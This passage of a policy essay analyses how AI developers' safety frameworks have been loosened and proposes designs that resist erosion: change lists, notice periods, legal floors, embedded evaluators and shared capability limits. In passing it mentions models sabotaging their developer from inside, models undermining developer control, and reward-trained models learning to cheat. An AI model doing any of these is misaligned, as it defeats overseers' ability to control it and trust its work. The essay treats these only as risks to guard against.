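Finally, it matters who approved the change and whether they gained by it. Directors who approve a looser rule may be right, but they also benefit if the company can release its model sooner. Anthropic's policy provided for a yearly outside review, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check whether the board had approved a revision, but not whether the revision was a good idea. Independent approval doesn't prove that a decision was good either, since outsiders may know less about the technology.

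### When rivals do not follow

Of the reasons a company might give for weakening a commitment, the hardest to judge is that competitors never made the same promise. This is often true, but it may have nothing to do with how dangerous the company's own models are.

The argument for accepting it is that pausing alone can make the world less safe. Suppose a careful company contributes 2 points to the risk of a catastrophe and two careless rivals contribute 4 each, making 10 in total. If the careful company pauses, its 2 points disappear, but its customers, investors and engineers may move to the rivals, who then work faster, and the world also loses some safety research. The pause does harm if this raises each rival's contribution to 5.5, for a total of 11, but helps if it raises each to only 4.5, for a total of 9. The argument therefore depends on how strongly rivals would react, which nobody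 has measured. A short pause would probably move fewer customers and engineers than a long one.

A pause could also change what governments do. GovAI's researchers thought it would credibly signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it could prompt action on the wider problem. But a pause could also make the company look alarmist and help its competitors raise money.

The main objection to a promise that lapses under competition is that it fails when people need it. A company two years ahead of its rivals can pause for six months and still be well ahead, and it might do so without any promise. The promise matters most when a rival is close behind and the directors are tempted to carry on, but an exception for close rivals removes it in that situation.

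Supporters can fairly answer that a conditional promise still has a use, since two companies that would both rather stop together than race may each need to hear the other say "we will pause if you do". But the starting point matters when neither can see what the other is doing. GovAI's researchers note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. Since version 3.0 it has started from weaker safeguards, which it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. With full information, the two approaches might lead to much the same result. Without good information about its rivals, a company would keep stronger safeguards under the old approach than under the new one.

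Staying in the race also helps only if the careful company behaves differently from the others. If it matches their speed and safeguards, it just adds another competitor. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the best solution would probably be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. GovAI's researchers replied that by this logic the company should push harder for regulation, and that its efforts so far seemed to lag behind. Amodei's later call for AI guardrails, in the essay that revealed Anthropic's training delay, partly answers that objection.

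Competition can be a good reason to limit a promise, but "our rivals did not follow" is not enough by itself because it is easy to say. A company that relies on this argument should identify which rival has weaker safeguards, estimate how that rival would react to a pause, and restore its own safeguards if the rival improves.

### Verdicts on four revisions

| | Anthropic 2.2 | Anthropic 3.0 | OpenAI's competitor clause | EU postponement |
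|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence? | None cited | Some, on testing and politics | No specific rival cited | Yes, the standards were missing |
| Reason named beforehand? | No | Yes, but the condition had not been met | The clause names a reason for later cuts | No |
| Just before the rule applied? | Eight days before a release | As models neared a threshold | No known case | Yes, though proposed eight months earlier |
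| Same reason accepted for tightening? | In principle | Partly | No | Only in the Commission's plan |
| Protection replaced? | No | By reports and goals | By conditions on using the clause | No |
| Who approved it? | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board | OpenAI | Parliament and the member states |

**Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy** narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing a model. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its policy page. How minor it was depends on how many people count as a "sophisticated insider", which the company defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic didn't publish that number.

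Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks matter more than theft by a few employees is reasonable for biological weapons but weaker for models that automate AI research. Anthropic wrote that the danger from these models generally comes from a model sabotaging the company from inside, not from theft. But a thief could use such a model to speed up their own research, and ASL-3 had to be good enough until a model could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The exclusion may also weaken protection against criminal hackers, whom the standard still covered, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's access.

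The timing also counts against Anthropic. In its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic wrote that it had already considered whether it might need them for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it had time to correct the standard before the last week. In its favour, it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model required it.

On balance this looks like erosion, though perhaps on a small scale. The number of employees in the excluded group could change that verdict, as could an audit showing that Anthropic already met the old standard when it changed the rule.

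The best argument for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is that the old version discouraged honesty. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have to pay for very costly safeguards or pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. GovAI's researchers saw three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it but use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third, partly because the second would tempt the company to play down how much risk it was adding.

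Anthropic had also learned that its thresholds were hard to measure and that governments were slow to act. But not all of its reasons were new. RAND's report on securing model weights came out in 2024, and Anthropic listed it as guidance in version 2.2. In the same version, Anthropic called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning" and promised to run exercises for situations such as pausing training. Nine months later, it withdrew the promise to pause.

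Anthropic had said in advance, in its escape clause, that competition might lead it to lower its safeguards. But it acted before the clause's condition was met, since by its own account the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

The replacements have value. Risk Reports cover some models that the company uses only internally, and GovAI's researchers knew of no other leading developer that gave such structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. But Anthropic also dropped its duty, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The GovAI researchers suggested other promises that Anthropic could have made alone with a fairly light burden, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

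Anthropic was therefore justified in rewriting its promise to pause unilaterally, but it didn't show that it had to remove the promise. It could have promised a pause of limited length, which would have answered much of the objection about falling behind. The new reports are an improvement, but withdrawing the promise completely was erosion. An estimate of how rivals would have reacted to a pause could change that verdict, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

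OpenAI's competitor clause sets out in advance when the company may lower its safeguards, which is better than inventing an excuse afterwards. But it lets OpenAI lower them if a rival is careless without requiring it to raise them if a rival is careful, so the clause's expected effect is to weaken safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is better in this respect because it includes a promise to try to match a rival's stronger safeguards where the cost is similar.

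OpenAI has not publicly used the clause, so there is no evidence that it has reduced any protection. The exception is badly balanced, but it is too early to call it erosion. A firmer judgment would require records showing whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has relied on rivals' risks when approving ordinary releases, where the clause's conditions don't apply.

The EU's delay to its high-risk AI rules had the clearest new evidence of the four cases, because anyone could check that the technical standards were missing. It also had the most independent approval, since the European Parliament and the member states don't profit from selling AI systems, although companies that do had lobbied them.

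The Commission's original plan could have tightened the timetable to some extent as well as loosened it, since early standards would have brought the duties into force earlier. The final law has fixed dates, which give companies more certainty but remove that possibility. Legislators also provided no protection for people before those dates.

The missing standards justified delaying the duties that depend on them. But the postponement also delayed duties that need no technical standard and exempted many of the systems launched during the delay, so it was only partly justified. Whether 16 months was a reasonable length depends on when the standards are ready.

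## Designs that resist each mechanism and still allow change

By the time a reviewer finds that a revision weakened a commitment, the company has usually released the model. A better-designed commitment would be harder to weaken from the start. *Slippery Slope Arguments* (Volokh, The Volokh Conspiracy) ends by describing a world in which slippery slopes would be rare. In that world, well-informed people with firm views compare the original rule, the compromise and the extreme, and pick one. Several of the designs below try to make real decisions more like that. All of them reduce flexibility somewhat, and a determined company can find a way around any one of them.

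### Binding oneself, with an exit

The political theorist Jon Elster gave the classic account of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). People bind themselves by changing something in the outside world to make themselves more likely to act in a certain way later. Ulysses needed ropes and a crew with wax in their ears because resolving to sail past would not have been enough. By this standard, Anthropic's promise to pause bound the company only weakly. Its reputation and its recruits' expectations put some outside pressure on it, but it could release itself from the promise by publishing a new version.

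Elster had treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but by the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he had come to think that the people who write them often want to bind somebody else, such as their opponents or the next generation. A society also has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments. And a rule that nobody can break in an emergency may do more harm than the temptation it guards against. Like the people who write constitutions, a chief executive who signs a strict framework is partly binding others, including successors and investors who never agreed to it and may feel free to drop it.

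In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modeled how a trade agreement might allow temporary exceptions. Governments sign trade agreements without knowing which industries will later demand protection. In the model, a government under unusually strong pressure may raise a tariff for a while if it accepts a penalty, and it then returns to the agreement. The penalty must be high enough to stop governments from using the exception all the time, but low enough that they would rather accept it than leave the agreement.

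Suppose an AI company could gain each quarter by skipping its outside tests. The gain is 2 in 60 per cent of quarters, 6 in 30 per cent and 20 in the remaining 10 per cent. If the company abandoned the testing rule permanently, it would lose 15 in reputation, after subtracting anything it would save later.

| Price of skipping one quarter | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Skips the tests every quarter |
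| 4 | Skips them in 40 per cent of quarters |
| 10 | Skips them in 10 per cent of quarters, then resumes |
| 18 | Never pays, but abandons the rule the first time the gain is 20 |

Any exit penalty between 6 and 15 keeps the tests going in nine quarters out of ten. Most safety frameworks impose a very small penalty for an exit. OpenAI's competitor clause requires a public acknowledgement, and Anthropic's old one required an investment in lobbying for regulation. A company could instead pay into a fund for independent testing each time it used the clause. Setting the amount is hard because nobody knows in advance how large the temptation will be.

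### A list of every change

The easiest protection against small-change tolerance is a complete list of changes. Zhu proposes that a company revising its framework should list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. A marked-up version of the framework would do this automatically.

California's required justification and the EU code's changelog fall short because a company can satisfy both with general statements. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its promises in version 3.0, but it didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its promises about security audits to a separate compliance document. OpenAI's 2025 changelog had twelve items, but none disclosed that a promise to "continue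 to enable external research and government access" had become discretionary. Overall, itemised changelogs did only slightly better than prose announcements. On Zhu's strict reading, the changelogs left 61 per cent of material changes undisclosed, compared with 70 per cent for the announcements.

A list barely limits flexibility, since the company can still change whatever it likes. It may deter a few harmless corrections, because staff have to write an entry for each one and lawyers will be reluctant to label anything "weaker". A company could most easily evade the duty by marking every edit and leaving readers to work out which ones matter. In the marked-up comparison that Zhu checked, the markings didn't show whether two of the five material changes were weaker or stronger. A company can also move a promise into another document, so the duty has to cover companion documents. The EU's AI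 Office already receives every framework update from the companies that signed the code, so it could make the comparisons itself.

But a list of changes since the last version still resets the point of comparison each time, so once a year a company should also compare its current text with the first one. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 looks like an improvement on version 3.0, but a comparison with version 2.0 shows that it still lacks the fixed baseline for AI research and the names of the safety councils. The longer comparison can also help a company, as it would Anthropic, whose latest threshold for automated research partly returns to its own version 3.0.

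The first version may have been wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own, and it would be silly to keep listing the removal of that rule as a loss forever. A company should be able to retire part of the baseline by giving its reasons once and getting an outsider to agree.

### Numbers, and someone to interpret them

A numerical threshold resists drift because reviewers can compare each model's score with the threshold instead of with the previous model's score. In the earlier example of a vagueness slope, the company released models scoring 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, down to 0.10. A rule against releasing anything below 0.50 would have stopped it at the tenth step.

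xAI's limit on dishonesty shows what a number can and can't do. Outsiders could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it, but they couldn't overrule xAI's answer that it didn't apply to coding models. A number still needs somebody to decide which cases it covers.

AI companies now interpret their own safety commitments, as OpenAI did when it read an extra condition into its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. In content moderation, Meta has an outside interpreter, the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but it can reject the board's advice on policy. A similar body for AI could have ruled on OpenAI's reading before the model's release.

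However, numerical thresholds go out of date, because models outgrow a test within a year or two and developers can train for it. A company therefore needs a way to replace the test without lowering the standard, for instance by running the old and new tests on the same models. Waiting for a ruling would also delay some releases. Evasion would still be possible, because an interpreter depends on the company for its facts. In 2021 the Oversight Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. A company that loses an argument about what its rule means can also rewrite the rule.

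### Making the second step harder

A notice period deals with that last problem, particularly if it applies only to loosening. A company could tighten a rule immediately, but a looser rule would take effect only after 90 days. Under this rule, Anthropic's change to its insider-security standard on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, and Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May, would have had to meet the old standard. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays any change to the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election.

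Delay alone doesn't stop a cost-lowering slope. After a 90-day wait, the company that has exempted its smaller models from testing will still lose little by exempting the rest. An independent approver can stop the slope if required to assess the total change since the first version. In the earlier example, dropping the second half of the rule brought the company a net gain of 1, but dropping the whole rule openly at the start would have saved it 7 and lost it 10 in reputation. The approver would judge the change by the second comparison.

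The approver needs a different procedure when a compromise is unstable. In the example with 100 voters, a discretionary rule replaced a binding one by 70 votes to 30, then lost to no rule by 65 to 35. Suppose instead that scrapping this compromise automatically restores the binding rule. Voters then choose between the two rules, and the discretionary one wins again by 70 to 30. Anyone who wants no rule must propose it as a replacement for the binding rule, and that proposal fails by 65 to 35. The compromise survives because supporters of the binding rule and supporters of no rule can no longer combine to scrap it.

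OpenAI already has a partly separate approver. When the company restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments that kept safety and security decisions under the control of its nonprofit, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). This gives a say to people with different legal duties, but their independence in practice depends on who they are and what the company's staff tell them.

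These safeguards slow down policy changes. Anthropic revised its policy four times in just over three months in 2026, and 90 days' notice would have delayed several useful clarifications that were bundled with looser terms. Companies could reduce the delay by publishing changes that tighten the rules separately from changes that loosen them. They also need a way to make emergency changes when a rule is causing harm, such as a monitoring requirement that exposes users' data. An emergency change could take effect at once and lapse after 60 days unless the approver confirmed it. Companies could evade the safeguards by calling a loosening a clarification, so the approver should decide which label fits.

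### Floors that a company can't lower

An approver cannot protect a safety commitment if the company can replace the approver. This is the danger in a political-power slope. The usual safeguard is a minimum standard set in law, which still applies if the company dissolves its safety team.

California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks but sets almost no minimum standard for what the frameworks contain. Amodei has since proposed five principles for further legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. A legal minimum of this kind would also give some protection against momentum and attitude-altering slopes, since a lost argument or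 a rival's looser policy wouldn't change it.

Non-regression rules forbid a return to weaker protection. Under their 2020 trade agreement, the European Union and the United Kingdom may not lower their labour and environmental protections below the levels in force at the end of that year if doing so affects trade or investment between them. That condition leaves room to weaken protections when such an effect is hard to prove. The United States lost a case against Guatemala in 2017 under a similar clause in another trade agreement. The panel accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce some labour laws, but found that the United States hadn't proved the required effect on trade.

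This is the most rigid of the designs. A non-regression rule for AI that protected every existing test would preserve useless ones. It could protect the overall level of safety instead, but someone would then have to judge whether two different safeguards are equally good, which would make the commitment vague again. Legislators can also repeal a floor, or set it so low that companies treat it as all that can be expected of them.

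### Assessors from outside

Normalisation of deviance works because the people who accepted the last exception also judge the next one. An outsider who didn't approve the earlier exceptions can compare a new one with the original rule.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked that evaluators keep editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company.

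Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his promise on 12 September. On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | One limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
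| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers a single run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms vary. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce accepts no fee, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI approves the visiting staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to a safety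 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

That is less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers agreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so it is too soon to say that the company has broken the pledge.

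Even with better access, the pilot would have two weaknesses as a safeguard against normalised departures. Six weeks or four months is short compared with the years over which NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals. The announced tasks also concern how models behave and whether monitoring catches it, whereas an assessor looking for normalisation would need to see OpenAI's exceptions to its own framework, with the reasons staff gave for each, and check whether those reasons had become routine.

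Redaction is the simplest way to weaken an outside assessment, though the terms of publication have improved. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before it was published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. However, METR was free to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. Readers learn how much is missing, though they still can't check the conclusions.

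Outside assessment takes staff time and creates some security risk, but it limits a company's flexibility very little because the assessors only report. They can't make the company act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if the findings don't affect real decisions. Assessors who hope to be invited back also have a reason to be lenient. Fixed terms and a rule that the company can't choose the next assessor would help reduce that incentive.

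### Competitor clauses that expire

A competitor clause becomes safer if an outside party must confirm that a rival's safeguards are weaker, if the company's permission to relax its own safeguards expires, and if the company must then restore them to their original level. World Trade Organization rules on emergency tariffs have all three features. Before imposing one, a government must investigate and find that a surge in imports is causing or threatening serious injury to an industry. The tariff can last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the government must relax it gradually if it lasts more than a year.

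Confirmation reduces the repeated errors that let two companies slide from 100 to 95, 90 and 85 as each underestimates the other. Some errors would remain, so the companies must return to 100, not to the last permitted level.

Expiry clauses are harder to get right. In the earlier case, Y cuts its safeguards to 80 in an emergency, X matches it, and both stay there. If each company's permission to stay at 80 expires after six months, but the company can renew it by showing that its rival is still at 80, both can keep renewing truthfully forever. The clause therefore has to rule out, as grounds for permission, any cut that a rival made under the same kind of clause, or set one date on which both companies return to their earlier safeguards.

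The drawback is that when a rival really does stay careless, the careful company must keep proving its case or restore safeguards that put it at a disadvantage. A company could also evade the process by lowering its safeguards first and defending the decision later. The United States, for example, imposed emergency tariffs on steel in March 2002 and removed them about 20 months later, in December 2003, after losing at the World Trade Organization. In AI, a delay that long would span several generations of models, so the company's case has to be confirmed before it lowers any safeguards.

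### A treaty that can change quickly

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is often cited as a binding agreement that kept pace with science. It did so through two procedures for change.

Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Changing the limits on a chemical already listed takes an "adjustment", which works as follows:

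1. Expert panels review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. Any proposed adjustment goes to all the member countries at least six months before they meet.
3. The countries try to agree unanimously. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones.
4. The new limit binds every member six months after the official notice, with no need for ratification.

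The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and adjustments in 1992 moved the deadline to 1996.

The procedure depends on a common unit. The treaty multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by a factor for its power to destroy ozone. A country using 100 tonnes of CFC-12, with a factor of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, with a factor of 0.8, has a total of 140. If it must halve that total, it can reach 70 with any mix it prefers. The common unit also lets everyone see whether a proposed limit is tighter or looser than the last.

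AI developers could copy this two-speed approach. Their frameworks might let a technical panel update tests and numbers quickly, but require a slow procedure, with notice and outside approval, to change what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

The analogy fails in several places, though. AI safety has no equivalent of the weighted tonne. Changing tests and numbers is also one of the main ways companies have loosened their frameworks, so commitments could erode through the fast procedure itself. Under the treaty, governments rather than chemical makers decide on adjustments, whereas AI companies mostly adjust their own rules. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which reduces the incentive to stay out.

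Above all, protecting the ozone layer became cheaper as industry found substitutes, so the adjustments mostly made the rules stricter. Where substitutes were poor, countries used exemptions. Developed countries were due to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005. The United States obtained exemptions for that year that let farmers and others use more than a third as much as the country had used in 1991. More capable AI, by contrast, needs stronger safeguards, which may become more expensive. An adjustment also takes about a year from proposal to effect, which is slow for AI, though fast for a treaty.

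### What binding rules may cost

Companies may promise less if their promises are more binding. Some evidence supports this. Companies that wrote their first frameworks in 2025 included escape clauses from the start, and Meta declined to sign the EU's code.

A smaller promise can give more protection if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a company makes a promise of strength 10 but has only a 30 per cent chance of keeping it when it matters. The expected protection is 3. If tighter rules lead the company to promise 6 but raise the chance to 90 per cent, the expected protection is 5.4. If the rules are so tight that it promises only 3, the expected protection can't exceed 3, even if the company is certain to keep its promise. The designs are therefore worth having up to a point. Companies may promise more if they can withdraw with a penalty than if they can't withdraw at all, and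 a legal minimum limits how little they can promise. The objection that strict designs lead companies to promise less is strongest for voluntary commitments, because companies can choose to sign nothing.

Rigid rules can also preserve early mistakes. If OpenAI had been unable to change its 2023 definition of Critical cyber ability, for example, it would have kept a test that hardly any model could meet. But the correction made the threshold easier to reach, which tightened the commitment, so a notice period that applies only to loosening wouldn't have delayed it.

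Rules that are too strict are harder to handle. Anthropic found that testing every three months left too little time to develop better tests. If it had been required to give 90 days' notice before switching to testing every six months, it would have had to run about one more round on the old schedule. That delay is a small drawback compared with the risk that a company will relax a rule just before it applies. Non-regression rules could keep an overly strict rule in place indefinitely, so they suit a few basic protections better than a whole framework.

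### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, a commitment designed to change. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles: the limits may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers may pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to people's ability to keep monitoring AI behaviour.

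The proposal rightly specifies in advance the reasons for loosening limits, and rightly applies the same limits to all the leading developers, so a careful developer wouldn't fall behind by keeping its word. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which a shared limit would spread among developers.

However, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to those that didn't. If each company judges its own safeguards, the standard for "sufficient" could weaken over time, like any other vague standard. The two principles also cover when a limit can rise, but not when it should come back down, for example if monitoring stops working. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there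 are no limits. That goes too far, since a limit can constrain developers until it is raised, but the criticism will be hard to rebut until somebody proposes a specific number.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

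Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But he argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the stage that follows.

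Kaplan's figures, as the Chinese technology blogger 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports them, show how large the gap can be:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A company could also stay just above the limit and make all its further progress through reinforcement learning. That could be worse than no limit on loss, because a model that learns from rewards may learn to cheat to get them.

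This is a strong objection to using loss alone, but Pachocki had suggested using other measurements with it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Each is harder to measure than loss, and companies would have to agree on how to measure it. A broad index would be harder to game, but somebody would have to choose its tests and update them as models improved. A company close to the limit would have a reason to argue for different tests, so before any of them got close, developers would need to agree on who chooses the tests and how much notice to give of changes.
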